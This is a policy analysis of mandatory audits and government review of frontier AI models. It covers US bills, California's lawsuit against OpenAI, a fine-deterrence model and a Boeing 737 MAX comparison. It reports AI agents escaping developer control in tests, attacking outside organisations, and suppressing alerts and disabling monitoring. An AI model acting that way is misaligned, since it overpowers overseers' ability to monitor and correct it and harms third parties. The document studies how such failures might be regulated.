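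In the United States, federal testing is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November that would make it compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

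No federal law requires an independent audit. Illinois seems to have gone furthest among the states. Its SB 315 appears to make the largest developers hire outside auditors to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, though no such audit seems to have taken place yet. In a letter to Senate leaders, the AI policy group ARI (2026) and other organisations argue for a national requirement, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

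The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own audit rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The bill had not become law by 1 December. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects divided government to make the timing of any law uncertain.

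CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory audits. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. Supporting such laws is only weak evidence of good intentions, because a federal law would also bind the companies' competitors, and both the FRONTIER Act as introduced and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules.

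### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. He then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

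The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI made misleading public claims that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state says that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes to it.

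In California's complaint against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta says the company admitted to his office that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. He described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Readers can't tell how many were serious without knowing how OpenAI counted them. The total seems to have become public only because a government asked for it.

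The state says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Instead, OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the subpoenas produced little that wasn't already public. A company can contest a subpoena's scope, and the state then needs a judge to enforce it. A lawsuit should help, because it lets the state's lawyers question witnesses under oath, as Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever.

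OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. He has a point about OpenAI being singled out, since Anthropic's models also attacked outside organisations and California does not appear to have sued Anthropic. Bonta has been investigating xAI since January, but over sexual images made with Grok. Even if every developer shares the problem, OpenAI could still have misdescribed it.

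No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law. By early December no ruling or formal answer from OpenAI appears to have followed.

The suit may also make developers less candid. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to keep such findings to itself. A legal duty to report them would remove much of that choice.

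### When a fine deters concealment

Suppose a developer cares only about money. Let *p* be the probability that a regulator detects concealment, *F* the fine and *G* what the developer gains by concealing. Concealment pays on average when

*G* > *pF*

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the probability of being fined is 0.2, the expected fine is at most 0.6% of turnover, or $120 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. If hiding a bad test result let that developer launch on time and gain 1% of turnover, or $200 million, its expected net gain would be at least $80 million.

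California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A developer that faces both this and a fine keeps its gain only if it isn't caught, so concealment is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pF*, where *p* is the chance of being caught, *G* is the gain and *F* is the fine.

| Chance of detection | Gain above which concealment pays, with a 3% fine | The same, if the developer also forfeits the gain |
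|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% of turnover | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 0.75% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 12% |

Taking back a developer's gains from a violation has a large effect when detection is likely, but hardly any when detection is rare. Better inspection therefore makes existing penalties more effective, while harsher penalties may achieve little without it.

The EU's fine is also less severe for a fast-growing company, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If turnover has tripled since then, a 3% fine is only 1% of current turnover, and the expected fine falls to 0.2%.

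American state fines are mostly too small to matter on their own. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of $20 billion. California is suing for $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled Californians. California judges have considerable freedom over how to count violations, so OpenAI can't safely assume the lower figure.

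The power to demand documents adds deterrence, because a developer that might have stayed quiet has to produce the evidence, refuse openly or lie in writing. The EU's maximum fine for refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model is also 3% of turnover, but a developer can't hide a refusal, so the expected fine could be as much as the full 3% instead of 0.6%.

The Commission can also threaten a developer's sales, because it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, a six-month ban on its products there would cost it 10% of its annual revenue, more than three times the largest fine. The threat is credible only if the Commission is willing to take a popular product away from millions of people.

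### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that can keep a product off the market may still approve a dangerous one if the company has most of the knowledge about it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Software called MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

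The FAA had long authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, because they knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did and the agency had too few engineers to do everything itself. But Boeing paid and managed these employees. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX cites an internal survey in which 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

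Like Boeing in its competition with Airbus, AI developers compete to release products they understand far better than governments do. A developer can also test one checkpoint and release another, much as Boeing changed MCAS after officials had formed their view of it. The FAA could have demanded any document about MCAS, but its officials had no reason to ask about a change they had not heard of.

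The main difference between aviation and AI is that nobody could fly passengers in a 737 MAX without the FAA's approval, whereas no American agency has to approve an AI model. The FAA had a duty to check the aircraft, which it delegated, but the federal government has mostly not taken on that duty for AI. Aviation also has detailed standards, and a crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders for independent investigators, while an AI failure may leave only logs that the developer controls.

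China's aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did. The European Commission could provide a similar check on AI developers by testing a model that American agencies had not examined, as long as it doesn't rely on the same documents and company-chosen tests.

Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but in 2020 it gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it and made companies liable to penalties for interfering with them. AI regulators will probably also have to rely on people inside the companies, because most of the expertise is there. Regulators can at least insist that those people report to them directly, and that a developer tell them when it changes something they have already assessed.

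### Objections to compulsion

The EU's rules partly address developers' worry about leaks. Appointed experts must keep what they see secret and follow security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. But the power to switch off logging, which stops the developer from watching the tests, could also remove the record of who copied the weights. An independent party could keep sealed logs and open them only after a suspected theft.

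Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws mainly cover. Brundage and colleagues' basic audit would cost up to $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million. Delay could cost much more, since a 60-day review might let a competitor release first. Giving every developer the same deadlines would reduce that disadvantage, except against foreign competitors the law doesn't cover. Separate demands from many states would also waste engineers' time, but states could accept one another's audits and keep the right to ask further questions.

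Governments may also lack the skill to use what developers show them. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who introduced the American AI Security Act with a Republican colleague, argues that outside testing organisations can't replace government reviews because they lack capacity and security clearances. Government agencies have the clearances but struggle to match AI companies' pay. The EU's approach is to appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Considering those contracts is sensible, but the best evaluators have often already worked with developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experienced evaluators and independent ones.

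The most serious objection to these powers is that governments could misuse them for political ends. A government that can search a developer's records or delay its products can punish a company it dislikes, or press it to build what officials want. This worry is more than theoretical, because America's federal testing centre has reportedly been asked to report informally to a White House office. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

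Courts can limit the danger. In the EU, a developer sees the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine and has at least 21 days to answer them, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Anthropic's draft bill would go further. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and that it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

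That threshold would make it hard to shut down a company's model for political reasons, but it would also prevent the government from blocking a model that threatened $900 million in damage. A lower threshold makes more sense for inspections than for bans, because an unjustified inspection wastes a company's time and may expose its secrets, while an unjustified ban could ruin the company. Legislators could therefore let regulators inspect a model on modest suspicion but require a judge's approval to block its release.
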